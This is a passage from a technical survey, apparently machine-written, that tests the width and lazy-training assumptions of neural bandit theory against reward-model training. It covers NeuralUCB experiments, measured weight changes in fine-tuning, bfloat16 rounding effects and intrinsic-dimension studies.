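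The experiments of Verma and colleagues, which use 50 units per hidden layer, depart from the theorem in two further ways. The theorem assumes rewards no larger than 1, but one of their reward functions is 10(xᵀθ)², where x and θ each have five entries drawn between −1 and 1. This function averages about 5.6 and has a maximum of 250. Even a reward gap of 10 would lower κ to 0.000045 and raise the factor 1/κ³ to about 10^13. The experiments also compute the uncertainty bonus from gradients at the current weights, recalculated for all past pairs in every round, whereas the theorem uses gradients at the starting weights. In a lazy network, the two sets of gradients would be nearly the same.

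These experiments show that the algorithms can work when the proof doesn't apply. Verma and colleagues found lower regret than with linear methods and presented this as support for the theory. But a network whose features changed during training could have produced the same result.

### Trained features against fixed features

In a more informative comparison, Zhou and colleagues tested NeuralUCB alongside NeuralUCB₀, their variant that fits only the network's first-order expansion. If training were lazy, the two should perform about equally well.

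The synthetic tests used inputs with 20 entries, four options per round and three nonlinear reward functions, two quadratic and one cosine. The tests on real data turned four classification datasets, including MNIST's handwritten digits, into bandit problems where the learner receives a loss of 1 for choosing the wrong class. Both algorithms used networks with one hidden layer, and Zhou and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs. They also tested a second pair of algorithms that explore by occasionally choosing an option at random, one with a trained network and one with fixed tangent features.

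The trained network had lower regret than its fixed-feature counterpart in both pairs. Since the result doesn't depend on how the algorithm explores, the advantage probably comes from better predictions. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a trained network predicts rewards better than a fixed tangent-feature map, and noted similar findings in supervised learning. The fixed-feature version was also tuned more extensively on the synthetic data, with a search over four parameters.

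Even so, the comparison doesn't show that trained features would beat the infinite-width kernel. At a width of 20, the fixed version had only 420 random features, and a wider network would have had more. On the real data, Zhou and colleagues also saved memory by keeping only the diagonal of the matrix that records which directions past data have covered. In NeuralUCB this affects only the bonus, but a least-squares fit normally uses the whole matrix, so the shortcut could also have made NeuralUCB₀'s predictions worse. The experiment does show that these small networks did not behave lazily, because a lazy network would have gained little from training its features.

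### Exploration with the last layer only

Later proofs need much less width, though each involves a tradeoff. In *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020) train the hidden layers but compute the uncertainty bonus from the last layer alone. The last hidden layer turns each input into D numbers, which are the features for an ordinary linear bandit. Every J rounds, the algorithm retrains the hidden layers from their original random weights.

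Their regret bound has two parts. One grows as D√T, as in a linear bandit. The other is of order m^(−1/6)·T·E, ignoring logarithms and powers of the depth and of D. Here E measures the distance between the network's scores and the true rewards. If E stays bounded, a width of T³, or 10^12 in the worked example, keeps the second part to order √T. But if the typical error per input doesn't shrink, E can grow as √T, and the required width becomes T^6, or 10^24.

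A lemma in their appendix is stricter and requires the width to exceed a multiple of J^18·L^16·log³(TK)/δ^6. Here L counts hidden layers, so the example has L = 2. This expression is about 4 × 10^15 if the algorithm retrains in every round and 4 × 10^51 if it retrains every 100 rounds, as Xu and colleagues did in their experiments. The lemma also prescribes a step size which, with its constant set to 1, would be below 10^−32 for those experiments, whereas they used 10^−5.

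The T³ figure depends on another assumption that is hard to satisfy. Xu and colleagues assume that the tangent features of two inputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. In their network the gradients grow as √m, and a positive λ₀ seems to force the differences between gradients at different inputs to grow at the same rate. The "constant" would then also grow as √m, so the second part of the bound would rise with width instead of falling.

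The network in shallow exploration resembles a reward model because both end in a linear layer. But the lemma requires m to exceed D by a factor that depends on depth, and a transformer's final representation is as wide as its hidden size, so D = m. The linear part of the regret is also large. With D = 4,096, D√T exceeds T until T reaches about 17 million comparisons.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm had lower regret than NeuralUCB on all three datasets at a width of 2,000. On one of them, it took 783 seconds, compared with 19,028 for NeuralUCB.

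### Smoother activations and data collected in advance

Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, replace the ReLU with max(0, z)^s, which becomes smoother as s increases. Their main theorems require a width above some unspecified polynomial, but two of their results have explicit rates:

- The entries of the finite network's kernel come within a distance a of their infinite-width limits at a width of order 1/a², where the earlier proofs needed 1/a^4. By the argument that produced the condition for expressing the reward linearly, T^4·K^4/λ₀^4 would then become T²·K²/λ₀².
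- The error bound for the trained network contains the term √(T³/(λm)), which falls below 1 at a width of order T³/λ, or 10^12 in the example.

The error bound also has an advantage for reward models because it covers data whose inputs do not depend on the label noise, as when a developer collects all the response pairs before anyone judges them. For such data, the multiplier on the uncertainty no longer contains the effective dimension, which made the margins so wide in the worked example. However, the result applies to a squared-error fit of numerical rewards, so comparisons would need a new proof.

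The difficulty returns when an algorithm chooses its own data. Salgia and colleagues point out that for ReLU networks with d-dimensional inputs, the best known bound on the information gain, which is closely related to the effective dimension, grows as T^((d−1)/d). NeuralUCB's regret bound multiplies this by √T, so it grows faster than T once d exceeds 2. Kassraie and Krause (2022), in *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret*, had solved this problem by limiting how far the choice of new data depends on earlier outcomes, which gave a bound that grows as T^((2d−1)/(2d)).

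For inputs with ten entries, the regret bound grows as T^0.95. For a language model's embedding with 4,096 entries, the exponent is 0.9999, and the bound on regret per round falls by only about 0.1 per cent over 10,000 rounds. Smoother activations lower the exponent, to 0.875 for ten entries and s = 2, but make almost no difference at 4,096 entries.

Salgia and colleagues add that algorithms of this type explore too much in practice. They propose an algorithm that exploits good options sooner. It had the lowest regret in their tests, which ran for 2,000 rounds with networks of 20 to 80 units.

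### Online regression inside a ball

*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* describes an algorithm that doesn't use uncertainty estimates. After each round, the algorithm takes one gradient step, then moves the weights back into a ball around their starting values if they have left it. It chooses options at random, giving lower probability to those with worse predictions.

With smooth activations, the loss inside the ball is convex up to an error of order 1/√m. The regret of the regression includes T times this error, so a width of order T² keeps that term constant if the ball's radius is fixed. In the example, T² is 10^8, but the required width also includes a factor that is an unspecified polynomial in the radius and depth. The resulting bandit regret grows as √(KT) and does not depend on an effective dimension.

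This result bounds the learner's total regret but gives no margin of error for the reward gap between two particular responses, which is what would be useful for a reward model. The weights must also stay in a ball close to their starting values, a restriction that ordinary reward-model training doesn't have. The bound includes the loss of the best network in the ball, which is negligible only if that network fits nearly all the labels, including their noise.

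The same smoothness would also greatly weaken the width conditions in the dueling proof. If the curvature falls as 1/√m throughout the weight radius, the linearization error of a single score is of order T/(λ√m), instead of the ReLU bound of order m^(−1/6)·(T/λ)^(2/3). Carrying this through the proof at fixed depth and λ lowers the gradient condition to T³ and the score and regret conditions to T^4. Much of the large exponent therefore comes from the kink in the ReLU, and most current language models use smooth activations.

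In the example, however, even T^4 is 10^16. With a width of 4,096 and constants set to 1, the bound on the linearization error of one score would be about 156, which is far below 23,000 but still too large to be useful.

### Logistic loss with a margin

The smallest widths come from supervised classification. *Polylogarithmic Width Suffices for Gradient Descent to Achieve Arbitrarily Small Test Error with Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer trained on the logistic loss, the width need only grow as a power of the logarithm of the number of examples. For 10,000 examples, even the cube of the logarithm is below 800. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to deep networks.

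Both results assume that a linear function of the tangent features, or something close to it, separates the two classes with a margin γ. The required width grows as a power of 1/γ. Under the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between −1 and 1, people choose the better option at most 88 per cent of the time, so at least 12 per cent of the labels contradict the true rewards.

A network with enough features can still separate such data, but only by fitting the noise, and the margin then shrinks as data accumulate. For example, if the tangent-feature differences of T comparisons are perpendicular and of length 1, the largest possible margin is 1/√T, so the required width is again polynomial in T. These theorems also concern how often a classifier picks the wrong class, whereas a reward model can rank nearly every pair correctly and still get the sizes of the reward gaps badly wrong.

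### The same conditions in 2026

The original conditions are still in use, even though weaker ones exist. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (May 2026) studies preferences that arrive late or not at all, and it still requires a width of order T^14. Two of its other conditions contain the eighth and fourteenth powers of τ, the weight radius, where Verma and colleagues have T. This is probably a misprint, because the radius shrinks as the network widens, which would make those conditions easy to meet.

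A more serious problem is that the paper's stated radius does not follow unless every answer arrives in time. The paper corrects for missing answers by dividing each answer that arrives by ρ, the probability of arrival. For an answer in favour of the first option, the loss at a score gap z becomes log(1 + e^z) − z/ρ, which falls without limit as z grows if ρ is below 1. The proof of the radius needs the data part of the loss to be non-negative, so that the penalty cannot exceed the total loss, but this correction can make the data part negative.

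### A pretrained transformer against the assumptions

The first step of the proof plausibly holds for a reward model. A model with 8 billion weights has far more tangent features than the 20,000 responses in the worked example, so the reward on those responses can probably be written as a linear function of the features.

Width and depth are harder to translate to a real language model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has a hidden size of 4,096, but its feed-forward layers expand this to 14,336, and each attention head has only 128 dimensions. The heads may matter most, because a single narrow layer can prevent lazy training.

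The model also has 32 blocks, each with several weight matrices, so L = 32 undercounts its depth. Even so, setting L = 32 in the worked example raises the width with recomputed powers from 5 × 10^55 to about 5 × 10^77. A transformer's residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, could well make the true dependence on depth weaker.

Pretraining removes the random initialization the proof relies on, because it makes the units in a layer depend on one another and on the data. It also leaves the infinite-width limit undefined, because a developer who wants a wider pretrained model has to train a new one, with different features.

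The proof also requires every score to be zero at the start and the gradients to be nonzero. A developer can get zero scores from a pretrained transformer by setting the new output layer to zero. But this also makes the gradient zero for every weight below that layer, so the first-order expansion contains only the output layer acting on the frozen representation. A random output layer avoids this but gives nonzero starting scores, which the developer would have to subtract. The scale of the random layer also affects the size of the tangent features of the transformer's own weights, so two developers who fine-tune the same language model can start from different kernels.

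Finally, the confidence region requires the gradient of the penalised loss to be zero when training ends. Developers often train a reward model for a single pass over the comparisons, partly to avoid overfitting, and so stop before the loss reaches a minimum. Stopping early can keep the weights close to their initial values, but the zero-gradient equation used to derive the error margin then no longer holds.

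## How far weights move in fine-tuning

Ordinary reward-model training lacks the penalty that the bandit radius depends on, so how far the weights move has to be measured. Researchers have measured this distance for text classifiers, instruction-tuned models and language models trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have published it for an open reward model and the model it started from, although the weights of many such pairs are public. The best substitute for a measurement is an estimate from the reward models' learning rates and step counts.

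### Measures of weight change

The most common measure is the relative weight change, as in the bandit example. For a single matrix W that changes by ΔW, it is

ρ = ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F

where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models trained on satellite data, computes ρ for each matrix. It also tracks whether the matrix's main directions survive and how many directions the update uses, since ρ shows neither. If someone computes ρ over a whole network at once, the large matrices dominate and a small one can change completely without affecting the result.

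The relative spectral change, ‖ΔW‖₂/‖W‖₂, compares the most that the update can stretch any input with the most that the original matrix can, so it reveals the small but concentrated updates discussed earlier. For a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a ρ of 1 per cent, the relative spectral change is about 1 per cent if the update is random noise and about 32 per cent if the update lies along a single direction. This measure can also mislead, because pretrained matrices often stretch a few directions very strongly, and an update can look small next to those while being large in the directions that most inputs use.

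A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its main directions. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares these values before and after training. Rotating a matrix changes nearly every entry but not its singular values, so the paper also measures the angles between the old and new main directions.

Angular distance is the angle between the old and new weight matrices, each flattened into one long vector, and is usually given as a fraction of 180 degrees, so unrelated matrices score 0.5. It ignores scale, so doubling every weight counts as no change. Cosine similarity contains the same information but makes small changes hard to see, because a relative change of ρ lowers the cosine from 1 by only about ρ²/2. A cosine of 0.9975, for example, corresponds to a relative change of about 7 per cent.

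The share of unchanged entries does not measure the size of the changes, and it depends heavily on the tolerance and the number format. The average percentage change per entry does reflect size, but weights near zero can inflate it because they can change by huge percentages. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports average changes of 13 to 26 per cent for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters after full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. In the same models, only 15 to 31 per cent of the entries changed by more than one millionth.

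### An estimate from Adam's step size

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, then multiplies the result by the learning rate η. Multiplying every gradient by ten therefore leaves the step almost unchanged. A weight with a steady gradient moves by about η per step.

Larger steps are possible but rare. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) prove that a step cannot exceed 10η under PyTorch's default settings, or 1.41η under the settings used to train several large language models. To reach even 6.6η under the defaults, they had to construct 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a run of large ones.

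After N steps at learning rate η, a weight has moved by about Nη if all its steps agree in direction, and by about √N·η if they behave like a random walk. With η = 10^−5 and N = 1,000, the weight moves by 0.01 or 0.0003. Miahi and Belilovsky found median weight sizes between 0.010 and 0.018 in five open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. If the weights follow a bell curve, their root-mean-square size is around 0.02, so the relative change is about 50 per cent when all steps agree and 1.6 per cent for a random walk. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which reduces both figures. A linear decay to zero halves the change when all steps agree and divides the random-walk change by about 1.7.

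Published reward-model recipes differ mainly in learning rate:

- *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024) uses 10^−5 for the language model and 10^−4 for the new output layer, for one pass over the data.
- *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a single pass over 92,858 comparisons of summaries.
- Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, use 10^−6 for a reward model that trains alongside the language model it scores, under a method called PRIME. The run makes 15 passes over two sets of mathematics problems, or roughly 3,500 steps if each batch of 64 gives one update.

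The table applies the estimate to these cases and to the 10,000 comparisons from the earlier worked example. It assumes batches of 64, a constant learning rate and a typical weight of 0.02.

| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Relative change if all steps agree | Relative change for a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 comparisons, one pass | 10^−5 | 156 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 92,858 comparisons, one pass | 10^−5 | 1,450 | 73% | 1.9% |
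| PRIME reward model | 10^−6 | 3,500 | 18% | 0.3% |

The output layer moves further relative to its initial size. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* initializes it with random entries of standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the hidden size, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096. A random walk of 1,450 steps at a learning rate of 10^−4 would move each entry by about 0.004, a quarter of its initial size. As in the two-weight network earlier, this change also alters the gradients of the layers below.

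### Testing the estimate on supervised fine-tuning

The two columns differ by a factor of 12 to 60, so it matters which one real training resembles. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) describes one run in enough detail to check. The run trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about 360 million weights outside its embeddings, on example texts for 1,840 steps, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10^−5 and cosine decay. A random walk under that schedule would move the weights a total distance of about 10.0. The reported norm of the update is 10.4, which is very close to this if that norm covers all the matrices together. The update is a relative change of about 3 per cent.

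*How fine can fine-tuning be?* (Radiya-Dixit and Wang, 2020) reports the same pattern for BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, fine-tuned on the eight tasks of the GLUE language-understanding benchmark. The runs took between 234 and 36,816 steps. The angular distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned attention matrices ranged from 0.001 to 0.027, which means relative changes of at least 0.3 and 8.5 per cent, respectively. Across tasks, the distance grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk.

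The estimated and measured sizes also roughly agree. Radiya-Dixit and Wang's pruning experiments imply that a typical BERT weight is about 0.05. For weights of that size and their learning rate of 2 × 10^−5, the random-walk estimate is 0.6 per cent for the shortest run and 8 per cent for the longest. The estimate is about twice the measured value at the low end and very close to it at the high end.

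However, the movement is not all noise, because different runs share part of their direction. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compares ten fine-tuned versions of an encoder that makes classification-like decisions. One version moved by 6.34 from released weights with a norm of 1,427, a relative change of 0.44 per cent. If the other versions moved about as far in unrelated directions, any two would be about 9.0 apart. The actual distances range from 6.5 to 7.8, which implies cosines of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 between the updates. The shared part probably affects the output more than its length suggests, because random changes spread over all directions and largely cancel.

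Even small weight changes can be essential to the result. When Radiya-Dixit and Wang froze BERT and trained only the last layer to recognise paraphrases, the model answered "paraphrase" every time. Its F1 score was 81.2, compared with 89.4 when they trained all the weights. The full run took only 345 steps, and the random-walk estimate for a run of that length is that the weights change by less than 1 per cent.

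### Larger models and specialised training

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared general language models with versions specialised for medicine. For Llama-3-8B, the cosine between the base weights and those of the medical model Aloe was 0.9975, a relative change of about 7 per cent. For Meta's own instruction-tuned version it was 0.9993, a change of about 4 per cent. The Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 pairs had cosines of 0.9998 or 0.9999, which correspond to changes of 1 to 2 per cent.

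Tanwar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alters the models only marginally, but their own tests show large changes in behaviour. The Llama base model never put its reasoning between special markers when asked to, while Aloe did so in 89 per cent of its answers.

Larger models may move less. Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPDF*, fine-tuned GPT models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters to turn tables of data into sentences. The larger model's weights moved a smaller angular distance in almost every layer. They attribute this to the larger model's better pretrained representations, which need less adjustment. But Adam's step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so a better starting point shortens the distance only if it makes the steps less consistent in direction or makes training stop earlier. A lower learning rate for the larger model would also shorten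 the distance.

Thangarasa and colleagues also pretrained versions of both models with three quarters of the weights fixed at zero, then trained all the weights during fine-tuning. These versions moved further, especially in the output projections of the attention and feed-forward layers. Some of the extra distance is inevitable because a weight that starts at zero can add to the update but not to the original norm.

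### Which matrices move most

An attention layer uses query and key matrices to decide which words attend to which, and value and output matrices to decide what information passes between them. Radiya-Dixit and Wang found that the value and output matrices changed considerably more than the query and key matrices. Freezing the key matrices barely lowered performance. Freezing the last two blocks and the word embeddings as well left 66 million trainable parameters and lowered the paraphrase score only from 89.4 to 88.7.

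Which layers move most in fine-tuning depends on how movement is measured. BERT's later blocks moved further than its earlier ones when measured by the sum of absolute changes, but less when measured by angular distance. Two studies of the same reward model weights could therefore report different layers as the most changed.

The problem is clearer in normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values. *LayerNorm* (2024) fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on GLUE tasks and found that, for most of them, the normalisation layer at the output of each block had the largest average absolute change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that normalisation layers hardly change in models trained by reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise reports a relative change of only 0.0005 per cent for the normalisation layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, against about 0.1 per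 cent for its attention and feed-forward layers. These models probably do train differently, but the contrast also depends on the measure and on how the files store the weights. Normalisation weights are often near 1, so the same absolute change is a much smaller percentage of them than of a weight of 0.02, and rounding is more likely to erase it.

### Unchanged entries under reinforcement learning

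Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights of public language models before and after reinforcement learning or preference optimisation. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights stayed the same to within 10^−5, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Some of the models were trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model. Among these, 81 per cent of the weights were unchanged in a model with 8 billion parameters and 95 per cent in one with 70 billion.

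DPO is the closest of these methods to reward-model training because it uses the same kind of data and loss. But DPO changes a model's probabilities for whole responses, while a reward model learns a new output from a new layer, often at a higher learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO at a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7, one twentieth of the 10^−5 in the 2024 reward-model recipe. So their percentages can't be used as estimates for a reward model.

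"Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models" argues that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the network. In one PRIME run, 72 per cent of the language model's parameters seemed never to change, and a further 8 per cent changed and then returned to their starting values. The main cause the paper proposes is training on data that resemble what the model would already write. DPO without prior supervised training on similar data left only about 7 per cent of the parameters unchanged. Even the sparse updates had nearly full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions.

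### How bfloat16 rounding hides small updates

Much of this apparent lack of movement comes from the number format. Developers usually store language models in bfloat16, which keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring values differ by 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, and rounding erases any change smaller than half that gap. Near 0.02, the gap is 0.00012, so a weight has to move by more than 0.00006 before its stored value changes.

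The random-walk estimate predicts very different results at different learning rates. After 1,000 steps at 10^−6, a weight has typically moved by 0.00003, and a weight of 0.02 has about a 95 per cent chance of looking unchanged. At 10^−5, it has typically moved by 0.0003, and the chance falls to 15 per cent. Reinforcement learning generally uses rates near 10^−6, and supervised fine-tuning uses rates nearer 10^−5. The estimate therefore roughly reproduces the contrast that Mukherjee and colleagues observed, without assuming a subnetwork.

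Miahi and Belilovsky tested the mechanism by training five models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, at a learning rate of 3 × 10^−6. At each step, about 99 per cent of the gradients were non-zero, yet about 99 per cent of the bfloat16 weights did not change. Their training code kept a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight, where small updates accumulate. A weight of 0.01 needs roughly 13 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes.

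Without a higher-precision copy of the weights, small updates are permanently lost during training. If the learning rate is 10^−5 and no step is larger than that, only weights smaller than about 0.004 in magnitude could change, which is roughly 15 per cent of them in a typical model. Most of the weights in a reward model trained this way would stay at their starting values.

Experiments with higher numerical precision or larger steps support the rounding explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* used 32-bit weights in all its runs, including those with DPO, and at most about one attention or feed-forward weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

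The tolerance of 10^−5 that Mukherjee and colleagues chose also raises the share of weights counted as unchanged, because bfloat16 can represent much smaller changes in small weights. With a tolerance of 10^−8, the unchanged share drops from 81 to 52 per cent in one model trained by reinforcement learning, and from 96 to 72 per cent in a preference-optimised model. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by counting weights as unchanged only if their stored values are identical. They find 36 to 92 per cent unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 19 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

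The share of unchanged entries also depends on how long training lasts. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) followed two models through reinforcement learning and found that this share kept falling. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same decline in PRIME, where the share levelled off near 80 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. Five reinforcement-learning runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same entries. In one block, the overlap between two runs (the entries changed in both, as a share of those changed in either) was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. When they rotated some of the matrices without changing the model's output, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level. They infer that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the updates.

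Rounding could also produce some of this pattern. A smaller change is enough to register in a small weight, so every run from the same model would show changes in the same small weights, and a rotation would move those weights, and the visible changes with them, elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues find that visible changes occur more often in small weights. Their measurements of singular values are harder to attribute to rounding. Reinforcement learning, DPO and a related preference method left the singular values nearly identical and rotated the main directions only slightly, while supervised fine-tuning changed both more. The lower learning rates of reinforcement learning may explain much of that difference, and a reward model trained at 10^−5 would have a higher rate.

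### The measured range and the bandit radius

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the same measure of weight change for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. It divides the sum of the absolute changes by the sum of the absolute values of the old and new weights, which gives about half the relative change. After reinforcement learning, the ratio was about 0.0014 for both Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 0.0035 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.0094 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The next table converts these and the other measurements to approximate relative changes. None of the models is a reward model.

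| Source | Training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Radiya-Dixit and Wang | BERT on GLUE tasks | 0.3–8.5% |
| Tanwar and colleagues | Instruction and medical tuning | 1–7% |
| *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* | Supervised, 0.5 billion parameters | 3% |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Supervised, 7 and 32 billion | 0.7–1.9% |
| *Altair-Nidhogg* | Decision encoder | 0.4% |
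| *Sparse but Critical* | Reinforcement learning, 7 and 32 billion | 0.3% |
| *What Broke & Why* | Reinforcement learning, 14 billion | 0.1% |

The lowest figures are uncertain, because rounding a weight to bfloat16 typically changes it by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent anyway.

In the worked example, with 10,000 comparisons and a width of 4,096, the bandit radius is a total distance of 3.1, however many weights the network has. For the example's small network, which has a single large matrix, that allows a relative change of 3.5 per cent, and most of the measurements are below this. A transformer with 8 billion weights of typical size 0.02 has a norm of about 1,800, so the same radius allows it a relative change of only 0.17 per cent. Every supervised run in the table exceeded that limit.

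Adam makes the limit harder to meet as models grow. It moves every weight by a similar amount, so the total distance increases with the square root of the number of weights, while the bandit radius shrinks with width. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 10,000 comparisons, the random-walk estimate of the distance is about 11 at a learning rate of 10^−5 and 1.1 at 10^−6. Only the lower rate would keep the model inside the radius, and only if its steps were not much more aligned with each other than those of a random walk.

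The supervised run on Qwen2.5-0.5B used about 9,800 training sequences, and its weights moved a measured distance of 10.4. If the model's hidden size of 896 is taken as the width, the radius for the same number of comparisons would be 6.6.

At a width of 4,096, the theorem's linearization bound applies only to distances up to 0.00006. Even the estimate of 1.1 is far larger, so these distances neither establish nor rule out linear behaviour.

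## Fine-tuning in random low-dimensional subspaces

Weight distances don't show how many directions fine-tuning needs. Researchers measure this by training a network whose weights can move only within a randomly chosen low-dimensional subspace. Language models often need very few directions, and a few hundred can be enough to adapt a model with hundreds of millions of weights. Success in a small subspace is not evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear.

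### The experiment

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the method:

1. Freeze the starting weights θ₀, a vector of D numbers.
2. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and freeze it too.
3. Set θ = θ₀ + Pz, where z is a vector of d numbers that starts at zero, and train only z.
4. Repeat with a larger d until the network reaches 90 per cent of the performance of ordinary training.

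The smallest d that succeeds is the intrinsic dimension. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a problem that has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group has to sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These are only ten constraints, so ten random directions are enough to satisfy them all.

Li and colleagues chose 90 per cent because the dimension needed to match full performance varied widely between measurements. It could be nearly as high as D when the comparison model was very well tuned.

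A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 directions, its intrinsic dimension, to classify MNIST's handwritten digits. Li and colleagues also tested 20 networks with one to five hidden layers and widths from 50 to 400. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24, while the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. In the standard theory, wider networks train more lazily, so this is an early hint that intrinsic dimension doesn't track laziness.

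### Making the projection affordable

For a language model, P is too large to store. RoBERTa-Large, a text encoder with about 355 million weights, would need 1.42 terabytes for a P with 1,000 columns, as Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They therefore use the Fastfood transform, which computes Pz without building P. It flips the signs of z's entries at random and mixes them with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular. It then shuffles the results, multiplies each by a random Gaussian number and mixes them again. Repeating this with new random numbers produces the update one block at a time. Memory use grows with D instead of D times d.

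Aghajanyan and colleagues also tested a layer-wise variant, in which each layer i has its own trained scale factor λᵢ:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

The scale factors let training concentrate the update in the layers that matter most for the task. They count towards d, so a model with m layers has d − m numbers left for z. Because each scale factor λᵢ multiplies z, the weights that training can reach no longer form a flat subspace. Even if the network were linear in its weights, its output would not be linear in the trained numbers.

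### RoBERTa and its relatives

Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on two paraphrase-detection tasks. MRPC has about 3,700 pairs of sentences, and QQP has 363,000 pairs of questions. For each model and task, they trained in 100 subspaces of 10 to 10,000 dimensions and tried four learning rates in each. The new classification layer was also trained inside the subspace, so d is the total number of trainable parameters.

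| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer-wise | QQP, plain | QQP, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The paper's well-known figure of about 200 parameters is the 207 for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC. The correct count of random directions is 322, which is still fewer than one per million weights.

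To investigate why intrinsic dimensions are so low, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks after every 10,000 updates. It fell throughout pretraining, although the model never trained on any of the tasks. Harder tasks had higher dimensions. Across eight families of pretrained models, those with more weights generally needed fewer dimensions on MRPC. The families also differ in their training, so size may not explain the whole trend.

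The threshold of 90 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy is easier to reach than it sounds. Answering "paraphrase" every time, as the frozen BERT did, is correct about 68 per cent of the time on this kind of task. If full fine-tuning reached 85 per cent, the threshold would be 76.5 per cent, which requires only about half of the improvement over that constant answer. For a reward model that ranks 70 per cent of pairs correctly, the threshold would be 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

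These results come from runs that restricted training to a random low-dimensional subspace. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown that ordinary gradient descent stays within such a subspace. Mukherjee and colleagues found nearly full-rank updates after reinforcement learning, which suggests that gradient descent doesn't stay within one, at least in that setting.

### Generation tasks and larger models

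The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning can also be high. In *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, Schioppa (2024) developed more efficient projections that allow much larger subspaces. Fine-tuning RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another took 8,192 dimensions with each of three projections. Fine-tuning BART, a model that generates text, to summarise news articles took 17 to 34 million dimensions when Schioppa scored the summaries by how many single words they shared with a reference. When the score used pairs of words instead, the intrinsic dimension was the size of the whole model, about 134 million. So the intrinsic dimension depends on the performance measure as well as on the model and the task.

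Measurements on newer and larger models mostly use directions that are not fully random. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) take the two directions that each weight matrix stretches most and train a few numbers that recombine them through fixed random matrices. Layers can share these numbers. Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised training on worked solutions reached 83 per cent with 13 numbers. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95 per cent and supervised training reached 84 per cent. Larger models in the same family needed fewer trained numbers to get close to full fine-tuning.

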